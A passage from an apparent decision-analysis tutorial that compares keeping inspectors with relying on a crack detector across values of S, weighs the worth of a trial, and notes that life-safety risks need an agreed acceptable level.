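| 0.40 | 0.342 | Keep the inspectors | $22,600 |
| 0.60 | 0.513 | Keep the inspectors | $33,900 |
| 0.80 | 0.684 | Rely on the detector | $40,000 |

If the owner only checked the number against a pass mark, the decision to accept or reject the detector would depend on a guess about S. But a $20,000 trial would be worth its cost in every row. The choice of test is therefore less sensitive to the guess than the decision about the detector, although a $30,000 trial would be less clearly worthwhile.

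These calculations treat the top claim as false if any part of the argument is false, and they count only money. If a missed crack could kill someone, the owner could not set the pass mark from repair costs alone. The owner and the regulator would have to agree on an acceptable risk, preferably before anyone assigned a value to S.
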